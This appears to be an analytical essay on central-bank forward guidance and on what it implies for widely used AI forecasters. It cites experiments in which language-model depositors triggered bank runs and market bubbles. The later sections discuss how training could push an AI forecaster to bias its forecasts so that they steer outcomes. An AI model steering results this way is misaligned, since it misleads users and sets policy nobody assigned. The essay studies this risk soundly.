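Caballero and Simsek cite several studies in which openness reduced uncertainty. Eric Swanson found in 2006 that as the Fed became more transparent, private forecasters predicted its policy rate better and were more certain of their forecasts. Briggs and colleagues found that forward guidance was among the reforms that most reduced the volatility of interest rates a year ahead. But inflation also became steadier in many countries as their central banks opened up, which would have made interest rates easier to predict anyway. Jain and Sutherland found no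 such benefit from publishing projections of the policy rate, so the evidence for openness in general is stronger than the evidence for publishing these projections.

Accountability is another reason to publish. The economist Claudia Sahm argues in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* (2026) that the Fed owes the public an explanation of its decisions in return for the independence Congress gave it. After the Fed left its rate unchanged in October 2026, Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, said the committee had signalled a gradual approach in September. Sahm found no mention of gradualism in the September statement or minutes.

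This argument mainly supports explaining decisions, which a bank can do without predicting the next one. It also supports publishing economic forecasts, because outsiders can't judge a decision without knowing what the policymakers expected. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* recommends naming the author of each dot and showing it beside that person's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth. Readers could then see whether someone wanted high rates because they expected high inflation or because they would respond more strongly to inflation.

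### When people rely too much on a public forecast

Morris and Shin made the best-known theoretical case against publication in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people want their actions to match both the true state of the economy and what others do. Suppose firms are deciding how much to raise prices. Each puts a weight of one quarter on the rise that future costs will justify and three quarters on matching other firms. Each firm has its own estimate of costs and also sees the central bank's forecast. The variance of the bank's errors is four times that of a firm's.

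A firm that cared only about costs would give the bank's forecast a weight of 0.2 and its own estimate 0.8. But every other firm has seen the forecast too, so it is also a good clue to what they will charge. If the others give it a weight of 0.5, the best weight for this firm is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5

The last 0.5 × 0.2 is there because the firm has to guess the others' private estimates and also uses the forecast for that. So 0.5 is the equilibrium weight.

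Now suppose costs justify a rise of 2 percent and the bank mistakenly forecasts 5 percent. The firms' own errors cancel out on average, but the bank's error does not. Prices rise by 3.5 percent on average. They would have risen by 2.6 percent if firms had given the forecast a weight of 0.2, and by 2 percent if the bank had published nothing.

The next table keeps the same preferences and varies the forecast's precision (1 divided by the variance of its errors). The variance of a firm's own errors is 1.

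| Precision of the bank's forecast, relative to a firm's estimate | Weight firms give the forecast | Average squared error in prices |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model actually favours transparency. However much people care about matching each other, making a public forecast more precise does harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as their private information. Publishing a forecast at least as precise as private information is always better than publishing none. Bauer and Swanson found that the Fed's forecasts are about as good as those of professional forecasters, and central banks with forecasts that good easily meet this standard.

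Morris, Shin and Hui Tong replied that this comparison can mislead when public and private information overlap. Suppose the bank and the firms rely on the same faulty statistics, which give them a shared error with a variance of 10. Each firm also has a separate error with a variance of 1, and the bank has one with a variance of 9. Overall, the forecast is more than half as precise as a firm's estimate. But publication can't remove the shared error, and apart from that error the forecast is only one-ninth as precise. Publishing it therefore does harm, though only a little in this example, where the average squared error rises from 11 to about 11.3.

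Woodford objected instead to Morris and Shin's assumption that one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so that matching has no value to society. When similar firms charge different prices for no good reason, customers buy the wrong mix of goods, so matching prices does have social value. If that value is large enough, more precise public information always helps.

Svensson and Woodford seem to have the stronger argument about economic forecasts. The danger is even smaller when a bank publishes its current view of its own policy, because, as Caballero and Simsek point out, the bank necessarily knows that view better than anyone else. But people can give too much weight to an old statement of that view. In a study that Warsh has cited, Eric Engstrom (2026) found evidence that market and survey expectations move away from the Fed's previous dots too slowly, which makes the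 errors in those expectations predictable.

### Officials who feel bound by their forecasts

Warsh's own case for saying less rests more on how publication affects policymakers. In his Jackson Hole speech *In Our Time* (2026), he argued that officials who make "quasi-commitments" on interest rates limit their freedom to make the right decision later. Economists often call this lock-in. Officials who depart from a published path may look inconsistent, and may impose losses on people who relied on it.

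Suppose a bank has published a path on which its rate will be 1 percent, but new data show that 3 percent would be best. If officials measure the harm from a wrong rate as the square of its distance from 3, and add half the square of its distance from 1 as a penalty for breaking their word, they will choose about 2.3 percent. The published path constrains them even though they meant it only as a forecast, unlike a promise of a boom after a slump, which is meant to bind them.

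Jeremy Stein and Adi Sunderam (2018) described a similar problem for a central bank that dislikes upsetting the bond market. It raises its rate in small steps, so traders learn that a small step means more are coming and react more strongly to each one. The bank then has a reason to take still smaller steps, which leave its rate further from where it should be and the bond market hardly calmer.

Christina and David Romer (2026) see the Fed's slow response to inflation in 2021 as a sign that guidance can keep a central bank from reacting quickly. The Fed had said it would keep its rate near zero until the labour market had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2 percent and was on course to exceed it for a time. It first raised the rate in March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by about 8 percent a year. But in December 2021 its policymakers still expected inflation to fall back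 quickly, so they would have been in no hurry to raise the rate even without the guidance.

Other countries' experience suggests that publishing a rate path need not prevent a quick response. Norway and New Zealand, which publish one, raised rates in September and October 2021, months before the Fed. Sweden's Riksbank raised its rate in April 2022, although the path it had published that February showed no increase until 2024. Central banks may find it easier to abandon a path they revise several times a year than a date they named during a crisis.

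### Australia's yield target

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its policy rate to 0.25 percent and began buying government bonds to hold the three-year yield at about the same level. It lowered both to 0.1 percent in November. Its 2024 guidance was conditional on inflation first being sustainably between 2 and 3 percent.

The yield target reinforced the guidance, because a three-year yield of 0.1 percent makes sense only if the policy rate is likely to stay very low for three years. But it also gave traders something to bet against. If a bond with two and a half years left would yield 0.8 percent without the bank's support, the bank has to pay about 1.75 too much for every 100 of bonds to hold the yield at 0.1 percent. Traders will want to sell it as many as they can. A government that defends an overvalued currency has the same problem.

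In late October 2021, figures showed underlying inflation above 2 percent for the first time in about six years. Traders sold the bond whose yield the bank was targeting, and the bank stopped buying it. Within days the yield was above 0.7 percent, and on 2 November the bank formally gave up the target. It raised its policy rate six months later, about two years earlier than its guidance had suggested.

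When the Reserve Bank reviewed the yield target in June 2022, it concluded that the target had lowered borrowing costs but that the disorderly exit had damaged the bank's reputation. The bank had focused on how bad the pandemic might get and had thought too little about what would happen if the economy recovered quickly. In a second review that November, it found that the public had paid more attention to the date in its guidance than to the conditions attached. It decided to give guidance more sparingly and to emphasize the conditions and the uncertainty more.

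The episode shows that abandoning a dated commitment is damaging. It is weaker evidence that such commitments lock a central bank in, because the bank abandoned this one once the data changed. The yield target also makes the episode an extreme case, since few central banks back their interest rate forecasts with unlimited bond purchases.

### The Federal Reserve since June 2026

Warsh does not want to end guidance altogether. He helped to introduce it as a Fed governor during the financial crisis and still thinks it was essential then. In June a reporter asked him whether markets would become more volatile without it. He answered that they work best when they respond to economic data instead of guessing how the Fed will respond, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). He also wants to avoid the reflection problem described earlier, so that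 the Fed can learn something from market prices besides what it has just told the market. But traders have always tried to anticipate the Fed, even when it published very little.

So far the Fed has changed its statement more than its projections. It published the dots again in September, still without one from Warsh, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (2026) reported. Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and former Bank of England governor Mervyn King lead the communications task force. According to LPL Research's *What We Know About the Fed’s Task Forces* (2026), Fisher has long warned that overly precise guidance can create false confidence, and King has criticised central banks for implying that they know more than they do.

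In June Warsh said he "wouldn't be surprised" if the Fed had a new communications framework by the end of the year. He hoped that most, if not all, of his five task forces would finish by then. But in October he said that one of them, the group studying the Fed's bond holdings, would probably report early in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026). He has not tied the communications review to that date, and in late November its timing was still unclear.

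Other officials have filled some of the gap. On 10 November Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said he was leaning towards a quarter-point rise in December and would consider half a point if monthly core inflation came in at about 0.3 percent or more. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) cites Aditya Bhave, a Bank of America economist, who judged that Fed officials had commented more in the previous two weeks than in any similar period since early 2025. Sahm now advises readers to follow John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, to learn what the committee thinks.

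The committee has not stopped relying on guidance either. According to the October minutes, some officials who wanted to raise rates said they could accept a pause if investors clearly understood that more increases were likely, which requires someone to tell them. In Kotok's *The Fed* (2026), the economist Martin Barnes supports Warsh's approach and says that if markets misjudge the Fed's intentions, it can correct them with a statement, but such a statement would itself be forward guidance.

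It is too early to say whether the change has made markets more volatile or forecasters more divided. The Fed made only four interest rate decisions between June and November. In the same period, a war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, a deal to end it brought oil prices down sharply, and the Fed raised its rate in September. Each of these events could also have changed how uncertain traders were about interest rates. Warsh noted in August that share prices were not very volatile, but company profits had grown by more than 20 percent in a year, which could have kept volatility low whatever the Fed said. A better test would compare uncertainty about American interest rates with uncertainty in countries that faced the same oil shock but whose central banks kept their guidance.

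### An announcement is also a shock

In August 2026, Caballero and Simsek set out a model in which a central bank can say too much or too little. Spending in the model depends on financial conditions, such as share prices and long-term borrowing costs. Some investors buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the economy, and this noise moves prices and therefore spending. The bank adjusts its policy rate only gradually, so it can't offset the noise by itself.

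If forced selling pushes share prices too low, professional traders can help by buying and waiting for a recovery. But they dislike risk, so they buy less if they are unsure what the bank will do next. Even if they think the bank's view of the economy is wrong, they want to know it because it will determine policy. By revealing that view, the bank makes future prices easier to predict, so traders absorb more of the noise.

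The drawback is that the announcement moves prices at once. If the bank says it expects strong demand next year and will probably raise rates then, borrowing costs rise today, although today's economy does not need tighter policy. In May 2013 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, said the Fed might slow its bond purchases in the next few meetings if the job market kept improving. Long-term yields and mortgage rates rose through the summer. In September the Fed left its purchases unchanged, which suggests it had not wanted credit to tighten so soon.

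The table applies the model's formulas to one set of illustrative values. The bank's reaction speed is 1, and its news about next period's demand has a variance of 4 and no lasting effect. The last three columns show the part of the output gap's variance that depends on how much the bank reveals.

| Variance of market noise | Best share of its news to reveal | Variance if silent | Variance at the best share | Variance if it reveals everything |
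|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

When markets are calm, traders have little noise to absorb, so the bank does best to stay silent. It should reveal more information as noise increases or as traders become more uncertain about policy. This supports Warsh's view that guidance is more useful in a crisis, but it also means that a bank that makes its policy harder to predict increases the value of the guidance it has given up.

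Caballero and Simsek do not claim to know how much guidance is right for the Fed, because that depends on the amount of noise and policy uncertainty. Their model leaves out overreliance on public forecasts and lock-in. They do recommend that banks talk about the financial conditions they want instead of the interest rate they expect. An interest rate forecast combines the bank's view of the economy with its view of markets. In the autumn of 2023, for example, long-term American yields rose by about a percentage point. If they rose because investors wanted more compensation for risk, the Fed had less need to raise its rate, but if they rose because the economy was stronger, it might have needed to raise it more. To set a target for financial conditions, the bank would need to judge only the economy. But the public would be unfamiliar with such a target, and the bank would have to estimate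 it from a model.

### Scenarios instead of one forecast

A bank can also publish several forecasts. After inflation surged, the Bank of England commissioned a review of its forecasting from Bernanke, who completed it in April 2024. He recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, which show uncertainty as shaded bands around a central forecast, and rely less on the central forecast itself. He advised publishing alternative scenarios instead, to show what might go wrong and how policy might respond. He deferred the question of whether the Bank should forecast its own policy rate.

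Suppose a central bank publishes a forecast that its policy rate will be 4 percent in a year, or 5 percent if energy prices jump and 3 percent if consumers cut back. If energy prices then jump, traders will expect a higher rate straight away, and the bank can raise it without seeming to break its word. If it had published only the 4 percent forecast, it would appear to be changing its mind. The scenarios also show traders how the bank responds to news, but only if the policy rate differs from one scenario to the next. Bauer and Swanson found that traders often misjudge this response.

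The Bank of England has adopted part of this advice. In 2024 it began organising its discussion around three possible explanations for persistent inflation. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 each member of its policy committee has explained their vote in a separate paragraph.

Warsh is sceptical of this kind of conditional guidance. In his August speech he said that economists do not understand the economy well enough to tell people in advance how the Fed would react, and that the factors that matter most change over time. A bank can't list every possibility, and few would have published a pandemic scenario in 2019. Scenarios are also harder to absorb than one number, and in Rholes and Petersen's experiment people used a projection less when it came with a band of uncertainty.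 Even so, scenarios seem a better remedy for lock-in than silence. Many Australians took a single date as a promise, and that mistake is much harder to make when a bank publishes two or three different paths for its rate.

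## What do these cases suggest about influential AI forecasters?

Everyone can read the scenarios a central bank publishes, whereas an AI system answers people one at a time, and nobody else sees most of the answers. But if millions of people ask the same system about inflation, house prices or the safety of their bank and act on the answers, its forecasts could also change the outcomes it predicts.

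### How accurate AI forecasters are

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won it before. De Neufville had already withdrawn, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a claim from the previous year that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

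Other comparisons suggest a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from the institute's own test. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the scores as 68.8 for the best AI forecasters, 68.9 for superforecasters (people with exceptional records) and 62.8 for ordinary people. Always answering "50 percent" scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered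 different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Harford adds that AI systems predict interest rate decisions about as well as markets do, but no better.

AI forecasters have done worse on unfamiliar events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters saw only a 5 percent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. AI has since solved one. An economy in which millions of people follow the same AI forecasts would also be unfamiliar.

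### Who acts on the forecasts

A contest entry has almost no effect on the event it predicts, so these results measure something close to private prediction. They show little about whether an AI forecaster could find a forecast that stays right after people respond to it.

Investors are the clearest case of people acting on AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one company founder describes turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, and another describes beating the stock market by 25 percent. Such trading can spread a forecast even if no one publishes it. If a firm's AI puts the chance of an event at 60 percent and the contract costs 40 cents, the firm buys and pushes the price up. Anyone who sees the new price learns part of the forecast without knowing its source.

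Many households already get financial recommendations from AI. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, cite an assistant from Ant Group that recommends investment products to tens of millions of Alipay users, and an Intuit app inside ChatGPT that suggests loans and credit cards. Such recommendations usually depend on a forecast. However, the number of users doesn't show how many follow the advice or what they would have done without it.

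AI forecasts, like the forecasts discussed earlier, should need people's attention and trust to have an effect. An assistant can get attention more easily because people consult it when they are about to make a decision. In an earlier example, a statement that reached one person in ten lowered inflation by 0.05 percentage points. If half the population had asked an assistant and responded as strongly, inflation would have fallen by 0.25 points. It is uncertain whether people would trust an assistant that much, because the survey experiments described earlier tested statements from central banks and newspapers, not AI forecasts.

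### Where the comparison with a central bank fails

An AI company doesn't set interest rates, so it can't use them to make its inflation forecast come true or give Odyssean guidance about them. It has to take people's responses to its forecast as given, like Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster.

An AI forecaster may influence the economy even if it has no inside knowledge and doesn't set policy. Random forecasts in bank-run experiments sometimes set off runs, even though participants knew that the experimenters had no inside knowledge. The International Monetary Fund doesn't set countries' budgets, but its growth forecasts appear to affect their borrowing. A widely used AI forecaster is more like the IMF than the Federal Reserve, especially if a few finance ministries or large investors rely on it.

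A central bank's forecasts also leave a public record, as do some AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities and reasoning from three AI companies alongside experts' forecasts, so readers can check them later. Nobody outside the company can check confidential answers this way. A legislature usually sets a central bank's aims, but an AI company normally chooses its own.

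Of the three differences Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe between machine learning and the economics of the 1950s, the most important here is that in macroeconomics a single forecast of the whole economy influences people, whereas a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person. The effect on the economy is the sum of their reactions. A person who reads a confidential answer can act on it, so in Grunberg and Modigliani's terms it is a public prediction. An assistant's estimate that houses in a town are 5 percent too cheap may be right for the first hundred buyers and wrong for the next ten thousand, because the first buyers will have raised the price.

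Predictions can change the information they are based on as well as the outcome. Suppose a lender's model scores people by how much they owe on their credit cards. Borrowers who learn this may pay off their cards just before applying and run up the debt again afterwards. This improves their scores but may not make them more likely to repay the loan.

The remaining difference is that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, unlike the 1954 papers, don't assume that a perfect private prediction is possible, because a machine learning model may be too simple to fit everyone even if nobody reacts to it. Such a model can end up in the echo chamber described earlier, even though a different model would have made smaller errors.

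A model's measured accuracy can improve because the model predicts better or because its predictions change what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Suppose a company's assistant gives renters their chance of buying a home within five years, and half would buy if they saw no forecast. A forecast of 50 percent that influences nobody has an average squared error of 0.25. If every renter instead sees a forecast of 10 percent, and this discourages so many that only 10 percent buy, the error falls to 0.09. The company's record improves, although the company knows no more about renters than before.

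### When everyone asks the same model

Many confidential answers can have nearly the same effect as one published forecast if they are similar enough. Take the earlier bank with 100 depositors, 20 of whom need their money early. Suppose each of the other 80 asks an AI assistant whether to withdraw and follows its advice, which is to withdraw one time in ten. If the 80 answers are independent, about eight of these people withdraw and the bank survives. If they all use the same model and get the same answer, there is a one in ten chance that all 80 withdraw. The average number of extra withdrawals is eight in both cases, but a run is much more likely with the shared model.

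This example assumes that people follow the advice without asking what others will do. Many depositors would want to know what other people's assistants had advised. In Fehr and colleagues' number game, private signals drew some groups away from the safe choice, but only when the signals nearly always matched. If people knew that a shared model's confidential answers nearly always agreed, those answers could probably coordinate them in the same way, though less reliably than an announcement.

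Fu and colleagues tested what happens when language models make the decisions themselves. In their simulated bank runs, 15 depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. In another setting, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower. The same model played every role in a simulation, and participants could not communicate. Every bank and borrower would have survived if nobody had pulled out. The table shows how many survived.

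| Model | Banks that survived, out of 5 | Borrowers that survived, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-terra | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-Sonnet | 0 | 3 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 2 |

Overall, 77 percent of the banks and 83 percent of the borrowers failed. Fu and colleagues set the finances close to the tipping point, so these figures are not estimates of how often real banks would fail. But when they made conditions more favourable for four of the models, only 3 of 20 banks survived. DeepSeek's results also show that a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

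Whether language models withdraw their deposits early seems to depend heavily on the bank's finances and the rules for withdrawal, as it does for human depositors. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Ruaño and Rajan (2026) compared a language model's choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment. The model mostly waited when the bank's vulnerability was low or medium, and early withdrawals became much more common mainly when it was high.

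Using several different models would not necessarily make a market safer. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models forecast prices in a laboratory asset market. The price followed the same formula as in the positive feedback markets described earlier, with a fundamental value of 60, but participants had to forecast one period further ahead. Human participants had produced bubbles in five of six markets. In markets with six copies of one model, five of the models produced bubbles, three produced prices that settled at or very near 60, and the other seven did neither.

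With one exception, each model either always or never produced bubbles in markets made up only of its copies. The copies' forecasts usually differed a little, but this did not change the overall result. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, but about half of the mixed markets had one. Some bubbles appeared after 25 calm periods. Mixed markets were therefore harder to predict than single-model markets, which could be very stable or very unstable depending on the model.

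Accurate forecasters can also make such a market less stable. Gemini-3-Flash always predicted 60 when it traded only with copies of itself. When it traded with five copies of a trend-following model, it started at 60, then began to predict the others' forecasts and followed the trend too. Its accuracy earned it an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position, but it made the bubbles shorter and sharper, while GPT-5 Mini made them milder. Newer models may behave differently, but the incentive would be the same, because the most accurate forecast in this market depends on what everyone else predicts.

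### More than one accurate answer

In theory, this market also has many forecasts that would come true. If everyone always predicts 60, the price is 60. Suppose instead that everyone expects the price to be 102 next period. The formula gives a price today of (102 + 3)/1.05 = 100. If they expect 104.1 in the period after that, next period's price will be 102, as they predicted. Forecasts come true on any path where the price's distance from 60 grows by 5 percent each period, at least until they reach the experiment's limit of 1,000.

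An AI forecaster that everyone followed could therefore have a perfect record on any of these paths. As before, accuracy is no basis for choosing among several forecasts that would each come true. This follows from the formula, so it holds for AI forecasters as well as human ones. Outside the laboratory, it applies only where outcomes depend strongly on what people expect of each other, as in bank runs or speculative attacks on a currency, and not to events like frost, which forecasts don't affect.

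Saxena and colleagues' results show that different models can lead to very different outcomes. But most of the bubbles grew faster than 5 percent per period and most involved biased forecasts, so the models were usually making mistakes rather than choosing between paths that would each have come true if forecast. The idea that an influential AI company could choose the economy's equilibrium is therefore an inference from economic theory and experiments with human participants.

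### Learning from prices that repeat the forecast

AI forecasters use market prices as evidence, and some of the companies behind them trade in the same markets. This could create the reflection problem that Morris and Shin described for central banks. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) shows what such prices can add to ordinary forecasts. On Kalshi, people can buy one contract that pays a dollar if monthly inflation is above 0.3 percent and another that pays a dollar if it is above 0.4 percent. If these cost 40 cents and 15 cents, traders see about a 25 percent chance that inflation will be above 0.3 percent but no higher than 0.4 percent.

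Angelini found that after inflation came in 0.1 points above professional forecasts, Kalshi traders put the chance that the next figure would exceed 0.3 percent about 4.7 percentage points higher. Yet their average forecast did not move systematically away from the professionals'. Kalshi prices also helped to predict high inflation when the two average forecasts were close. Traders who adopted an AI's single best estimate would have no reason to supply this information about risks.

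A shared AI forecast could make each trader more accurate but make a price that reflects their average forecast much less accurate. Suppose 100 traders each have their own estimate of inflation, with independent errors whose variance is 1. The average of their estimates has an error variance of only 0.01. Now they all see an AI forecast with an error variance of 0.25. Each trader does best to give it a weight of 0.8, which cuts that trader's own average squared error from 1 to 0.2. But they now share the AI's error, so the average squared error of their combined forecast, and of a price that reflects it, rises about 16-fold, from 0.01 to 0.16.

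The AI company could undo some of this damage, because it knows its own forecast. If it forecast 3 percent and the traders' average is 2.9, a weight of 0.8 on the company's forecast implies that the traders' own information pointed to 2.5 percent. But if the company wrongly believes the weight is 0.7, it will calculate about 2.67 percent. The danger is greatest when many people rely on a forecast and its maker doesn't know how heavily they rely on it. No study described here has measured such a loss from AI forecasts.

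### Would training bias the forecasts?

In the simplified version of Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, the forecast with the smallest squared error was 1.8, but the unbiased forecast was 2. An AI system could produce either, depending on how its developers train it.

Many developers retrain a model on recent data and treat those data as fixed. In the same case, an initial forecast of 3 leads to an average outcome of 1.5. A model retrained on that outcome predicts 1.5, which leads to an average of 2.25, and with further retraining the forecasts converge to 2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which such retraining converges. When the model forecasts a single number and is trained to minimize squared error, the outcome must change by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast. Farmers who expect last year's price reach the right price under the same condition.

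If developers instead try out different published forecasts and keep whatever leads to the smallest errors, training will settle on 1.8, even if nobody intends the bias. This conclusion combines two theories and hasn't been shown in a deployed system. It also applies only if the forecast has real influence. If the response to each point of the forecast were equally likely to be zero or 0.02 points, the best forecast would differ from the unbiased one by less than a thousandth of a point. Forecasters in contests therefore have almost no reason to bias their entries in this way.

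### What forecasters and regulators could do

Conditional forecasts would let an AI company state its assumptions about policy, and possibly about its own influence, but they are harder to make. Alexander reports that around November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts still rated them below the best superforecasters.

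A good conditional forecast can also be a poor guide to action. An accurate forecast of next year's inflation may be higher if the Fed raises rates than if it doesn't, because the Fed mostly raises rates when inflation is already a problem. But a policymaker wants to know what the rate rise would cause. One proposed method is to forecast separately for every combination of other relevant facts, then compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knew of at least one company that does something similar but knew of no studies of how well it works.

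The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing. The same method could measure a forecast's influence by comparing games where players see the forecast with games where they don't. Results from a game would not transfer directly to an economy, but they could show whether AI systems can account for the effects of their own forecasts at all.

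AI companies can easily produce scenarios, which could make a single number less of a focal point, as they may for central banks. Scenarios would help less if every assistant presented the same one as the most likely. Harford also points out that scenario planning is useful partly because experts and decision-makers have to think through the possibilities together, which people don't do when they ask a machine for finished scenarios.

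Companies could also disclose how much influence they expect their forecasts to have. For example, a company might say that inflation will probably be 2.3 percent, but would have been 2.5 percent if nobody had read the forecast. To estimate the difference, it could withhold the forecast from a random group of users and compare their behavior with that of other users. This would miss part of the effect, because people who never saw the forecast still face prices affected by those who did. *HouseholdBench* (2026) includes a related test of how well models predict changes in people's inflation expectations over a year of monthly surveys. The test would be only a starting point, because it measures responses to actual inflation rather than to forecasts.

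Only an AI company can tell how many people have received the same answer from its assistant. Publishing that figure would be useful for most topics but dangerous for a few. If a company announced that its assistant had advised most of a bank's customers to withdraw their money, the announcement would turn confidential advice into the kind of public signal that can start a run. It would make more sense for companies to report such figures confidentially to a bank regulator and publish totals for less fragile markets. This proposal follows from Morris and Shin's work on public information, but nobody has tested it on AI companies.

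None of these measures settles which forecast to give when any of several would come true. A company that picks the one with the best consequences is making policy, even if it only wants to help. If a legislature or regulator has set a goal, such as 2 percent inflation, a forecaster can at least state whether it used that goal to choose among forecasts. Otherwise, it can report that there are two possible outcomes and explain what determines which one occurs. That would be more honest than giving a single number, though it could frighten depositors who had not known that a run was possible.

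Changing the rules seems a safer way to prevent bank runs than relying on the forecaster. When Fu and colleagues let depositors form coalitions whose members promised not to withdraw, the share of banks that failed fell from 77 to 26 percent. Unpaid commitments worked better than paid ones, partly because promised payments added to the bank's debts. Across the bank and loan settings, trials succeeded 82 percent of the time if participants committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, and 37 percent of the time if they committed 10 percent or less. Deposit insurance gives human depositors a similar reason to keep their money in the bank, whatever their AI assistants predict.
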